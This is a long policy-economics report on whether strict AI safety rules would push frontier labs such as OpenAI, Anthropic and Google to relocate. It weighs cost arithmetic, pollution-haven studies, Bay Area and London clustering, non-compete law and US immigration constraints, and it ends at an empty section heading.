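# Whether safety rules would make frontier AI labs relocate

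## What it would mean for an AI lab to escape a rule by moving

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments have begun to write safety rules for these labs. The rules under discussion range from requiring developers to report test results to banning them from training a new model until they have shown that it is safe enough. Opponents of the stricter rules often reply that the labs would move to another US state, a more permissive country or, above all, China. If so, a place that adopted a strict rule would lose an industry and do little to reduce the danger. But if the labs were unlikely to leave anyway, legislators who heeded the warning would give up protection unnecessarily.

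The labs themselves have argued that regulation would push AI development elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that opposes this argument, traces it through their filings with governments. By Abiri's account, OpenAI warned Washington in March 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. A few weeks later, in a British government consultation on copyright, OpenAI wrote that investment in AI infrastructure was "only possible in jurisdictions where laws clearly support" research and development. In the same submission, OpenAI said that companies choose where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. Trade groups make a looser version of the argument. ACT's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* predicts that "capital and talent will migrate" if the United States copies Europe,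 though it is criticizing European competition law, not safety rules.

The claim that safety rules would make labs relocate is often made alongside the claim that rules would slow American labs where they are and let a foreign rival catch up. The second claim needs different evidence. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, complained in January 2025 that a Biden executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies" without asking whether China would do the same. An article in Lawfare reports that many in Washington regard domestic regulation as unilateral disarmament, a view it disputes. Individual researchers may also quit for an employer abroad while their old company stays put. A fact about any one of these three events is weak evidence about the others.

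Relocation matters most for affirmative safety requirements, which make developers show that a model is safe enough before they may train, use or release it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) contrasts this approach with risk management that accepts a lack of clear evidence of danger as sufficient. Regulators could instead demand evidence that developers understand how their systems work and can keep certain risks below an acceptable level. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting AI development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer supplies such evidence. The proposal borrows from nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission caps added cancer risk at 0.1% and applicants must show that their reactors stay under the cap. *Taking control* also acknowledges that "in practice, AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". A lab under such a rule could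 not tell whether approval would take three months or three years, and that uncertainty would be a stronger reason to look abroad than paperwork.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity happens so that a weaker rule applies to it. A lab can sometimes do this through paperwork alone. Relocation is a larger undertaking because the lab must move its research staff, leadership and control of training to another jurisdiction. An anchor is anything that makes leaving costly, slow or forbidden. Anchors can be commercial, such as a long contract for data-centre capacity, or legal, chiefly export controls, which require a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons.

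### Five things people call leaving

News reports and lobbying letters use "leave" for at least five different acts, and most of them are not relocation.

Reincorporation changes which state's or country's company law governs a firm. It can alter shareholders' rights and directors' duties without moving any researchers. Moving headquarters changes the official seat of management, which may mean relocating senior executives or changing little more than an address. Moving staff means relocating the people who design and train the models. Moving compute means shifting the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, on which the lab trains and runs its models. Withdrawing a product from a market, as Google did in China when it declined to comply with the censorship laws, doesn't require moving anybody.

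These acts do not always happen together in practice. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of how copyright reform would affect the economy, reports no known training of frontier models in British data centres. It also notes that firms and employees based in Britain do develop frontier models. The chips used to train those models are abroad.

How many of the five a lab would need depends on what it wants to escape. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company trying to escape the US government's leverage altogether would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property together, since a lab that still rented from American cloud providers would remain within Washington's reach. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* makes a similar distinction from the European side. After the Pentagon's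 dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, some Europeans talked of luring the company across the Atlantic. Leicht thought that was hopeless, but that allied democracies could quite feasibly attract a sizeable minority of American labs' compute and business activity. A new office or data centre abroad is a partial move of this kind, which expands a lab's operations but leaves control of training in the US.

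Abiri cites a poll by the industry group Tech Nation in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The UK government cites another, in which about one in three British AI start-ups were considering relocating. More than a quarter of those firms gave better funding and a larger market as reasons, while a little over 10% mentioned the regulatory environment. Both polls record only intentions, and they cover founders and start-ups, whose costs of moving are very different from a frontier lab's.

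### Rules on development and rules on sale

Whether a move lets a lab escape a rule depends on what triggers the rule. A place-of-development rule applies to companies that train models or operate labs in the territory, while a place-of-sale rule applies to companies that offer models there, wherever they made them. A lab that moves its training from California to Canada escapes a Californian rule on training and can still sell to Californians. If the rule instead covers every model on sale in California, the lab can escape it only by giving up its Californian customers, which it could do without moving.

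The legal scholar Anu Bradford built this point into her theory of the "Brussels Effect", by which companies come to follow strict European rules worldwide. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* applies the theory to AI. Two of Bradford's five conditions for the effect bear on relocation. The market must be large, so that abandoning it hurts the company, and the target of the rule must be "inelastic", meaning that a company cannot avoid the rule by moving the target elsewhere. Consumers are inelastic because a company that leaves a state cannot take the residents with it.

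Another condition is non-divisibility, which means that making one compliant product for everyone must be cheaper than making two. Josephson puts the chance that California's rules would spread at about 80% for rules on personal data in training sets, but only about 20% for rules triggered by the amount of computation used in training. The second figure is low partly because of doubts about political will and partly because a developer could offer Californians a less-trained snapshot of the same model. These are one author's judgements, and they concern whether labs would follow California's rules elsewhere, not whether they would relocate. Still, the snapshot example suggests that a lab could respond to a strict rule by offering a weaker product in that market, an option that discussions of relocation tend to leave out.

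British copyright law is a real example of a place-of-development rule. Copying protected works to train a model in Britain usually requires permission. In the United States, developers argue that fair use lets them train without a licence, and most frontier training happens in places like the United States. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that developers will often train models where copyright law is most flexible. It expects this to draw development towards those places, but says other factors matter too.

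A High Court ruling left developers able to train a model abroad and sell it in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* recounts that Getty dropped its main claim in June 2025 because it lacked sufficient evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November the court also rejected Getty's fallback claim, over offering in Britain a model trained overseas. Getty took that ruling to the Court of Appeal a year later, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

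The British share of the world's "notable" AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to around 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. The UK government thinks copyright is probably a barrier to training frontier models there, but it also names the supply of compute and the cost of energy as possible causes, and it has no way to separate them. There is also no record of a frontier lab that trained in Britain and then left. The case does show that a rule that applies only to development can leave a country with the products but without the training.

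One option the government considered would have closed the gap by requiring any model imported into Britain to have complied with British copyright law during its development, wherever that took place. The rule would then have depended on where a model was sold rather than where it was developed, which would have removed the reason to train abroad. The government judged that some overseas developers might delay releasing their leading models in Britain, or withdraw altogether, if licences cost a lot relative to the value of the British market. Britain is a mid-sized market, and developers would find it much harder to give up the American or European market over the same requirement.

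An affirmative safety requirement can apply to either development or sale. The ban in *Taking control* applies to development, so on its face a lab could escape it by training abroad. A legislature could instead forbid anyone to offer a model in its territory unless the developer had made the safety case before training it. That rule would apply wherever the lab moved, but it wouldn't cover a lab that used a model only internally, for instance to do its own research, because the lab wouldn't be selling anything.

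The regulator can also change the form of the rule after a lab reacts to it. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes this as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that finds the result too costly may withdraw from the market. In this game, relocation is a form of evasion, and it works only as long as the regulator tolerates it.

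Other countries' rules matter as much, because a lab that leaves one country has to operate from another. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible scenarios. If many countries keep their own rules and tolerate some regulatory arbitrage, a lab has places to go. If they harmonise their rules, it has few. If one large market sets the standard worldwide, as the EU did when Apple adopted its required charger globally, moving brings little relief. If every country insists on its own regime, a lab faces separate products or closed markets wherever it is based. Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to this last scenario, with some cooperation within blocs of allied countries. They also read the Trump administration's January 2025 order, which rescinded several safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. Their framework is a stylised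 model that does not estimate how often companies take any of these paths, but it shows that arbitrage could bring companies to the United States as well as drive them away.

### When moving would pay

A small inequality helps to keep these considerations in order. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real company. Suppose a lab compares staying and complying with moving away. Moving pays only if

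e × D × T > M + P × T + R

The left side is what the lab gains by moving. D is the yearly burden of the rule, e is the share of that burden the lab escapes by moving, and T is the number of years the advantage lasts. The right side is what the lab loses. M is the one-off cost of the move. P is the output the lab forgoes each year by working in a worse place, with fewer suitable recruits nearby or slower access to chips. R is the expected loss from retaliation by the government it leaves, which in the case of the United States could include refusing to let the chips leave the country.

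A hypothetical lab has revenue of $50 billion a year. Moving would cost it 5% of its output, or $2.5 billion a year. The lab would escape half of a rule's burden, because the other half depends on where it sells, and this advantage would last five years. One rule requires reports and costs the lab $200 million a year. Another requires approval before release and delays a fifth of the lab's revenue by six months every year, a burden of $5 billion a year ($50 billion × 1/5 × 1/2).

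| | Reporting rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly burden (D) | $0.2 billion | $5 billion |
| Burden escaped in five years (e × D × T) | $0.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Output lost in five years (P × T) | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Balance before M and R | –$12 billion | 0 |

Under the reporting rule, the lab would lose money by moving. The rule would have to cost it 25 times as much for the move to break even, even before counting the cost of relocating. The assumed $200 million is already a high figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the dangerous-capability tests required by light-touch bills would cost a company like OpenAI about $25 million a year. It bases this estimate on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing for roughly $5 million and $15 million, and compares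 it with a forecast of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6.

Whether moving would pay off under the approval rule depends on the assumptions. If the move escaped the whole burden instead of half, the gain would double to $25 billion and leave $12.5 billion to cover the cost of moving and any retaliation. If it escaped only a quarter, the lab would be more than $6 billion down even before the cost of moving. A lower P also favours moving. If P were 2% of revenue and the move escaped half the burden, the lab would come out $7.5 billion ahead before M and R. The horizon matters because this sketch assumes M and R don't grow over time. A lab that expects other countries to copy the rule within two years has little time to earn them back.

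The calculation treats delayed revenue as lost, which overstates the burden because some customers will wait. It also ignores what rivals do in the meantime, which understates the burden because a lab that falls six months behind a competitor can lose more than six months of sales. Finally, it omits the value of a threat. A lab can threaten to leave in order to get a softer bill, even when leaving would ruin it, provided that legislators do not know the value of the right-hand side of the inequality.

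The two cases show that a lab's staying put under a light rule is weak evidence that it would stay under a strict one. The transparency duties that the EU and California have introduced resemble the reporting rule. The inequality predicts that any lab with even modest ties to its home will stay under them, whether or not those ties are strong enough to keep it there under an approval rule. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, similarly distinguished measures that don't affect the speed of development, such as incident reporting, from strong rules on large training runs. For the second group, he considered it particularly important how far the United States could apply its rules abroad and whether a lab can "effectively move" to another country. He did not know the answers to these questions and asked readers who did to tell him.

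### What polluting industries did

Economists have debated for decades whether strict environmental rules push dirty industries to countries with lax ones, an idea known as the pollution haven hypothesis. Morgan (2009), reviewing research on where American firms put their plants, reports that earlier papers found at most a negligible link between strict rules and the location of new polluting plants. Later papers on the Clean Air Act typically found that tighter standards do deter new plants. Deterring a new plant is different from causing an existing one to close and reopen abroad. The AI equivalent of deterring a new plant would be a lab staying where it is but putting its next data centre or research office somewhere else.

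Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, asked why the effect had been so hard to see. They followed 382 US manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992 and measured the burden of environmental rules on each as its pollution-control costs divided by its materials costs. If American rules were driving production abroad, a rise in this burden would increase net imports (imports minus exports) as a share of the industry's shipments. The regressions controlled for tariffs, the industry's use of skilled labour and capital, and any fixed differences between industries and between years.

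Averaged over all industries, net imports barely rose with pollution costs. The elasticity was about 0.04, so a 20% rise in an industry's pollution costs went with a rise of less than 1% in its net imports, and the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average hid two patterns. In trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, the elasticity was about 0.2 and statistically significant. Poorer countries had weaker standards and were less likely to tighten them soon, which fits the paper's reasoning that firms would not move to exploit a difference they expected to be temporary. The time they expect the difference to last is T in the inequality above.

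The other pattern concerned mobility. Ederington and colleagues scored each industry on three things that might hold it in place: the cost of transporting its products, the capital it had sunk in buildings and other structures, and agglomeration, the gain in productivity that firms and workers get from being near others in the same field. For an industry in the most tied-down fifth on all three scores, the elasticity was again 0.04. For one in the most mobile fifth, the "footloose" industries of the title, it was 0.32, eight times as large. (The article's text describes these changes as decreases in net imports, which must be a slip: the coefficients are positive and the argument requires increases.)

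Industries with high pollution costs did not respond more strongly than other industries to an increase in those costs, and if anything seemed to respond less. Most of that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how easily each industry can move. Heavy polluters such as chemicals, petroleum and primary metals also tend to be hard to move.

For AI, this study supports the form of the inequality better than any particular numbers in it. It measures trade, and net imports can rise because foreign rivals expand, even if no American firm relocates. *Pollution Havens* (2022) makes much the same criticism of a group of papers that includes this one and Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*. All of them find that stricter US policy raises net imports, but none traces where foreign production goes. Pollution control also averaged only around 1% of the cost of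 materials, so the data contain few cases comparable to a rule that holds back a fifth of a company's revenue for half of every year. The study suggests that the intuition would apply "to any regulatory change", but leaves the extension to other kinds of rule for future work.

It is also unclear whether a frontier lab would count as a footloose industry. Sending a model over the internet costs almost nothing, which suggests that it would. But the data centres behind the model are enormous fixed investments, which would put the lab with immobile industries such as cement, although labs rent much of that capacity from cloud companies and so have not sunk all of the capital themselves. With all three scores entered together, only the one for plant costs remained statistically significant.

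Agglomeration was not significant in any version, but this gives little support to the view that labs would readily leave their cluster. The score measures how geographically concentrated an industry is inside the United States, and the authors warn that an industry may be concentrated because of a local advantage and still be able to move abroad. The highest-scoring industries were carpet mills and yarn mills, whose workers carry less of their firm's most valuable knowledge in their heads than AI researchers do.

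## Why AI researchers and labs cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's is an hour's drive to the south. CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), which summarises the property company's annual survey of technology workers, puts the average tech wage in the Bay Area at $195,142 a year, the highest in North America. The usual explanation for why labs pay this much is agglomeration, meaning that their researchers get more done near other researchers. If that is right, a lab that moved to escape a safety rule would lose an advantage it could not take with it. This would discourage labs from moving to escape a Californian rule as well as a federal one, since a move to Texas would take a lab out of the cluster just as a move to Canada would.

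### How a cluster raises output

Suppose a lab urgently needs an engineer who has kept a training run going across tens of thousands of chips. In the Bay Area, it can interview several who already live there and wouldn't have to move. In a city with only one lab, nearly everyone with that experience already works for that lab. People are also more willing to spend five years on a narrow skill if a dozen companies would pay for it, because a sole employer can hold down the wage.

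A bigger job market also improves matching, meaning how well people suit their jobs. A researcher who is very good at making models cheaper to run may do mediocre work on a team with other priorities. If other labs are nearby, she can move to one that needs her skills, and her old team can hire someone who suits it better.

Clustering also helps people share knowledge that nobody writes down. Labs learn a lot from failed experiments but rarely publish them. People talk about these failures over lunch and take the lessons with them when they change jobs. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that in industrial clusters "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries".

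Researchers have observed some of this knowledge passing between companies. *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* studied a large American co-working hub that randomly assigned offices to 251 start-ups. Start-ups were more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbour already used it, but beyond 20 metres a company on the same floor had no more influence than one on another floor. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov used location data from phones (425,000 of them, according to UCLA Anderson Review) to find out when workers from different Silicon Valley firms met, then checked whether their firms cited each other's patents. Because firms arrange meetings with people they want to learn from, the researchers isolated the effect of chance encounters by using meetings between workers at adjacent firms in unconnected industries, and still estimated substantial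 returns. Both studies measure what firms borrow from each other, but neither shows how much less a firm would produce if it moved away.

### What Kodak's decline did to Rochester

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tried to measure that loss. He used US patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to follow 109,846 inventors, roughly the top tenth by number of patents. The most productive inventors may prefer big clusters, so comparing inventors there with inventors elsewhere would not have been enough. He needed a cluster that had shrunk for reasons unconnected with most of the people in it.

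Rochester, New York, was such a case. In 1996 Kodak employed just over half of the city's inventors. Digital photography then destroyed the market for film, and by 2007 the number of Kodak inventors there had fallen by 84%. The whole cluster shrank by about half relative to other cities. Moretti excluded Kodak's own inventors and everyone else in photography, then compared the 1996 and 2007 output of each remaining inventor who lived in Rochester in 1996, including those who later left. Their output fell by about a fifth relative to that of inventors who had started in other cities.

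That estimate covers only people who patented in both years. When Moretti compared everyone who was patenting in each year, the relative decline was between 7% and 10%. He also worried that the decline might reflect lost business among Kodak's suppliers rather than a loss of shared knowledge. Kodak did not give him a list of suppliers, so he excluded technologies used by industries that typically sell to makers of photographic equipment, and the decline remained. Still, the evidence comes from one city, where Xerox, another important employer, was struggling in the same years. Moretti calls the result "by no means direct proof" of spillovers between firms.

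Moretti then looked at the whole country and found that the elasticity of an inventor's yearly patents with respect to cluster size was 0.0676, so a 10% larger cluster was associated with about 0.7% more patents per inventor. This small elasticity implies large differences in output because clusters vary so much in size. In 2007 the Bay Area had 26% of American computer-science inventors, New York 9% and Boston 5%. The median city, Gainesville in Florida, had less than one eight-hundredth as many as the Bay Area. The elasticity implies that an inventor who left the Bay Area would produce about 7% fewer patents in New York, 11% fewer in Boston and 37% fewer in Gainesville. P represents this kind of loss in the inequality for when moving is worthwhile, and the worked example there assumed 5%.

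These percentages are less reliable than they look. In a comment on Moretti's paper accepted by the *American Economic Review*, Wiebe (2026) found errors in the two tests Moretti used to show that larger clusters cause higher output. One test followed inventors who moved between cities, but the calculation did not use the change in cluster size that the move produced. Wiebe rebuilt the test and found no effect, though he notes that errors in the data about who moved could also produce a null result. The other test predicted a cluster's growth from changes in the number of inventors in other cities. Because the data were not sorted by city, the code subtracted one city's figures from another's. After Wiebe corrected this, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

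In his other corrections, Wiebe found that patents from larger clusters attract fewer citations each, possibly because firms there file weak patents to use in lawsuits. He also found that the link between cluster size and output is much stronger in the largest quarter of clusters, with an elasticity of 0.14, than in the smallest quarter, with an elasticity of 0.02. The positive link held only for the top 10% of inventors. Among the rest, larger clusters went with slightly lower output.

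Wiebe's *Moretti replication published in AER* advises, "Don't update too much on this paper," which seems sound. None of the ten problems it lists directly concerns the Rochester comparison, although that comparison draws on the same patent records. *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2025) also reports that an inflow of top inventors causes local inventors to patent more. The gain from clustering is therefore probably real, but the 7% estimate is not reliable enough to plan around.

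Patents are a poor guide to AI research. Moretti's data stop in 2007, long before the first large language models, and he notes that industries differ greatly in how much they patent. Makers of drugs and chemicals sought patents on more than two-thirds of their innovations, while makers of food, textiles and steel did so on fewer than 15% of theirs. A frontier lab has good reason to keep a training method secret instead of disclosing it in a patent. If much of its knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, distance may harm it more than patent data suggest. Video calls may not remove the advantage of being nearby, since inventors were more concentrated in the top cities in 2007 than in 1971, despite the spread of email.

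### Leaving alone and leaving together

Moretti's elasticity, whatever its true value, helps explain why a single lab would find it hard to be the first to move. If a lab employed 5,000 of the 100,000 specialists in a cluster and moved them all to a city that had 5,000 specialists of its own, they would then be working in a cluster of 10,000.

| Who moves | Specialists in the new city afterwards | Output lost by those who move | Output lost by those who stay |
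|---|---|---|---|
| One lab (5,000 people) | 10,000 | 14% | 0.3% |
| Half the cluster (50,000 people) | 55,000 | 4% | 5% |

A lab that leaves alone bears nearly all of the loss, and its neighbours lose too little to have a reason to follow. The numbers are invented, but Moretti's estimates for real companies show the same pattern. He calculated that Microsoft's presence raised the output of other computer-science inventors in Seattle by 8%, while Cisco's raised that of its Bay Area neighbours by only 0.2%. Kodak could drag Rochester down because it made up half of the local cluster, a far larger share than any lab has in the Bay Area.

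If half the cluster moved together, the movers would lose much less. A strict safety rule might make this easier to arrange by giving every lab a reason to leave at the same time. But the labs would have to agree on a destination, and each would be tempted to let the others go first, because a lab that stayed could hire employees who refused to move with its rivals. Staying would be less tempting if the rule were so severe that no lab could work under it, and a mass departure seems plausible only in that case.

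A single company has occasionally started a cluster elsewhere. Microsoft moved from Albuquerque to Seattle in 1979, mainly because Bill Gates and Paul Allen wanted to live near their families. Albuquerque had the more developed software sector at the time, but Seattle's grew around Microsoft into one of the largest in the country. Austin's technology cluster similarly grew around Dell, which its founder started in a university dormitory. Both companies were young when they settled in these cities, so they had few employees to persuade and little to lose. These cases suggest that strict rules could influence where somebody founds the next lab, but they are weaker evidence about whether an established lab would relocate thousands of people.

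### Why staff could refuse to follow

A lab cannot force its researchers to move, and California law makes it unusually easy for them to join a rival instead. In many American states, an employer can ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, which bars them from joining a rival after they leave, usually for one or two years. California has refused to enforce such agreements since the 1870s. In 1998, a California court refused to enforce one against an employee of a Maryland firm who had taken a job in the state.

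This rule helps know-how spread, because engineers can take what they have learned straight to their next employer. It also means that if a San Francisco lab announced a move to another country, its researchers could resign and start work at a competitor across town the following week. Many would want to stay because of a partner's job or children in school, and the competitor would be eager to hire them.

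Evidence that researchers care about non-compete rules comes from Michigan, which rewrote its antitrust law in 1985 and, apparently by accident, repealed an eighty-year-old ban on non-competes. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used patent records to trace inventors who changed both employer and state, and compared Michigan with states that kept refusing to enforce non-competes. The share of Michigan patents in the sample that showed a move to one of those states rose from 0.24% before the repeal to 0.32% after it. The equivalent rate in the comparison states fell from 0.20% to 0.13%, so Michigan's rate doubled relative to theirs.

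The effect was strongest among well-connected and highly cited inventors, whom a state would least like to lose. For Michigan inventors with more collaborators than the median, the rate rose from 0.21% to 0.51%, while for the rest it fell slightly. Highly cited inventors also showed a larger relative increase than others. The result held when Marx and colleagues excluded moves to California, whose weather or start-ups might have attracted people. They found no significant effect when they pretended that Ohio had changed its law instead, or that Michigan had done so in 1984 or 1986.

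The doubling starts from a tiny base, since an average rate of about 0.2% across 23,351 patents amounts to roughly 50 moves. Only 62 of the 1,527 moves out of Michigan that Marx and colleagues counted between 1975 and 2005 involved patents in computers or communications. The study is fair evidence that some talented people will cross state lines to keep their freedom to change jobs. It can't show that Silicon Valley exists because of the Californian rule, and it doesn't estimate how many AI researchers would turn down a move.

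A lab in a place that enforces non-compete agreements could keep its staff more easily, but its jobs would be less attractive to the most sought-after recruits. Employers evidently see some value in the agreements even where courts won't enforce them, since 58% of the California-based companies in one sample of large public companies used them.

### Where AI workers are in 2026

CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026) counts 751,000 technology workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada, 45% more than a year earlier, with the largest number in the Bay Area.

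| Metropolitan area | Workers with AI skills, June 2026 | Share of US and Canadian total |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 98,699 | 13% |
| New York | 67,949 | 9% |
| Seattle | 41,591 | 6% |
| Washington, D.C. | 33,515 | 4% |
| Toronto | 33,419 | 4% |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 29,840 | 4% |
| Los Angeles–Orange County | 28,600 | 4% |
| Boston | 27,494 | 4% |

A 13% share puts the Bay Area in the lead but is far from a monopoly. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reaches the same percentage by a different method, reporting that the Bay Area has 13% of all American job postings related to AI. Another Brookings article, *AI seems everywhere but regional readiness is uneven*, reports that thirty metropolitan areas account for two-thirds of those postings.

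AI skills are also spreading. CBRE found that the number of AI-skilled workers grew by 45% or more in Atlanta, Philadelphia, Dallas, Washington and Chicago. The Bay Area added more than 20,000 in the year. If the increase was close to 20,000, its AI-skilled workforce grew by about a quarter, well below the average for the two countries, and its share must have fallen. Mark Muro, one of the Brookings researchers, said in Route Fifty's *Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising* (2025) that the industry was still "dominated by the Bay Area", but that there was "quite legitimate diffusion of the elements of success".

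These figures, however, are too broad for the relocation question. CBRE's data come from LinkedIn and cover anyone in a technology job who has AI skills, including a bank's data scientist in Manhattan and a consultant who builds chatbots in Atlanta. Even in the Bay Area, only 52% of these workers are in the technology industry. The people who design and train frontier models are a far smaller group, probably a few thousand. Neither CBRE nor Brookings counts them separately, so a city's AI-skilled workforce could double without the city gaining any of them.

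Indirect evidence suggests that this smaller group is much more concentrated. CBRE reports that the Bay Area has attracted 80% of American venture capital for AI since 2020 and has most of the country's largest AI start-ups and two of the five top-ranked university programmes. Funding is an imperfect guide to where people work, since a company can raise money in San Francisco and hire elsewhere. But Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* reports that the Bay Area also had nearly a quarter of job postings in generative AI, the branch that includes language models, in 2023. That is almost twice its 2025 share of all AI postings. We would expect this difference if newer and more specialised work were more clustered than AI work as a whole. It does not show a decline, because the two figures use different definitions.

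### London as a second cluster

London is the best available test of whether frontier research can thrive outside the Bay Area. DeepMind started there in 2010 and stayed after Google bought it in 2014, although Google could have moved the team to California, where it had far more engineers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian research group, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. The combined lab makes Google's Gemini models and has its headquarters in London, 5,000 miles from its parent company.

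Many American companies have since come to London. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London*, reports that AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of offices there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024. Another 288,000 square feet were under offer. Anthropic took space for 800 people, about four times its London staff at the time. OpenAI opened its first permanent British office, and Google is moving teams into a new eleven-storey building in King's Cross. A developer who lets offices to such companies told CNBC that the moves were "all about talent".

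Office space is a crude measure of research. The 565,000 square feet in London include offices of firms such as Databricks and Salesforce, which sell business software, and a lab's office there will also hold salespeople, lawyers and lobbyists. By comparison, AI companies have leased nearly 11 million square feet in San Francisco since 2019. The influx of companies into London has also raised the pay that the city's own start-ups must offer, which suggests that London still has so few specialists that a few large employers can strain the supply.

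London arguably weakens the claim that labs are stuck in the Bay Area. DeepMind shows that people outside California can do frontier research and even lead it. A lab that already has an office, managers and several hundred employees in Britain has done part of the work of moving. It could make its next thousand hires in London and leave vacancies in San Francisco unfilled. After some years, most of its research could be in Britain without the lab having ordered anyone to relocate. Each new arrival would add to the local pool of researchers, so the disadvantage of working outside the Bay Area would shrink over time. The London office could also make a lab's threat to leave more believable.

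On the other reading, labs open second sites to reach people who won't move to California, and those sites then depend on the first. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* reports that 80.7% of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in another technology cluster. Such a firm can pass what it learns in one cluster to its staff in the others. Without a San Francisco headquarters, a London office would lose that channel. London also doesn't replace everything a lab has in America, because the models are still trained elsewhere.

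The second reading fits the record better so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have added London offices while keeping their leadership in San Francisco, and the Bay Area gained its 20,000 AI-skilled workers during the same period. DeepMind is a weak precedent for relocation because it grew in London and stayed near the people it had hired, much as the American labs have stayed near theirs. But the first reading describes a slower process that might not show up in total headcounts for years. An early sign would be a lab placing new research teams, and the people who decide what to train, in London while the equivalent groups in San Francisco stopped growing. That would depend as much on whether enough researchers could get visas to work in Britain as on office space.

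## How immigration law shapes where AI researchers can work

A lab that tried to move its San Francisco teams to London or Toronto would need the British or Canadian government to admit them. American AI research relies heavily on people from other countries, so many team members have permits with conditions that can keep them in the United States or force them to leave, whatever their employer decides.

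### Where the researchers come from

No public figures show how many people at the frontier labs come from abroad. The usual substitute is data on researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, took a random sample of 175 papers from the 2019 conference and traced their 675 authors. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 31% of the authors at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. The institute repeated the exercise with the 2022 conference, and MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* presents the results.

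| Authors of sampled NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working or studying at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working or studying at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Share of those at American institutions with a first degree from the US or China | 58% | 75% |

The conference was growing quickly, so a smaller American share doesn't mean that fewer people were working in the United States. Newer evidence is patchier but suggests the same trend. AI World's analysis of all the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 found that China had become the largest contributor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but that new talent is arriving at the lowest rate in over a decade.

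NeurIPS authors only roughly represent lab staff, since labs keep much of their best work unpublished. Where researchers went to college is also a crude measure of origin, because a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio counts as American. Still, a frontier lab whose staff resembled the 2019 sample would have recruited about two-thirds of its researchers from people who went to college in another country.

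### What American permits tie a person to

An Indian student who finishes a doctorate at Stanford and joins a lab in San Francisco would probably begin on Optional Practical Training, a work permission attached to her student visa. It normally lasts a year, and science and engineering graduates can extend it by two more. During that time her employer would try to get her an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers.

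An employer has to apply for an H-1B visa on the worker's behalf. The visa lasts three years and is renewable once. Companies compete in a yearly lottery for 85,000 new visas, of which 20,000 go to people with American graduate degrees. Universities and non-profit research bodies are exempt from this cap, which is one reason some researchers stay in academia. If a researcher with an H-1B wants to move from one company's lab to a rival's, the rival has to file its own petition, but she doesn't have to enter the lottery again.

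Someone with a strong record of publications or prizes may qualify instead for an O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability". It has no cap or lottery, but an employer or agent must still petition for her. A green card gives permanent residence, so its holder no longer needs a sponsor. Most employees get one through their employer, though people with exceptional records can apply for themselves. The law limits the share of green cards that can go to people from any one country, which makes the wait long for Chinese applicants and even longer for Indians.

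Suppose an American lab moves to Toronto. A researcher on an H-1B visa needs an American job to keep her status, so if she wants to stay, she has a short grace period to find a new sponsor. If the lab was also sponsoring her green card, that application could fail too. A colleague who already has a green card could lose it by living abroad for too long. Both have a reason to take a job at another lab nearby, which can hire either of them without going through the H-1B lottery. American immigration law therefore ties these researchers more closely to the country than to their lab, and this makes relocation harder in a way the lab can't change.

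A foreign researcher who is allowed to work in the United States may still not be allowed to work on every project. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with her as an export, even if she never leaves the country.

### The $100,000 fee

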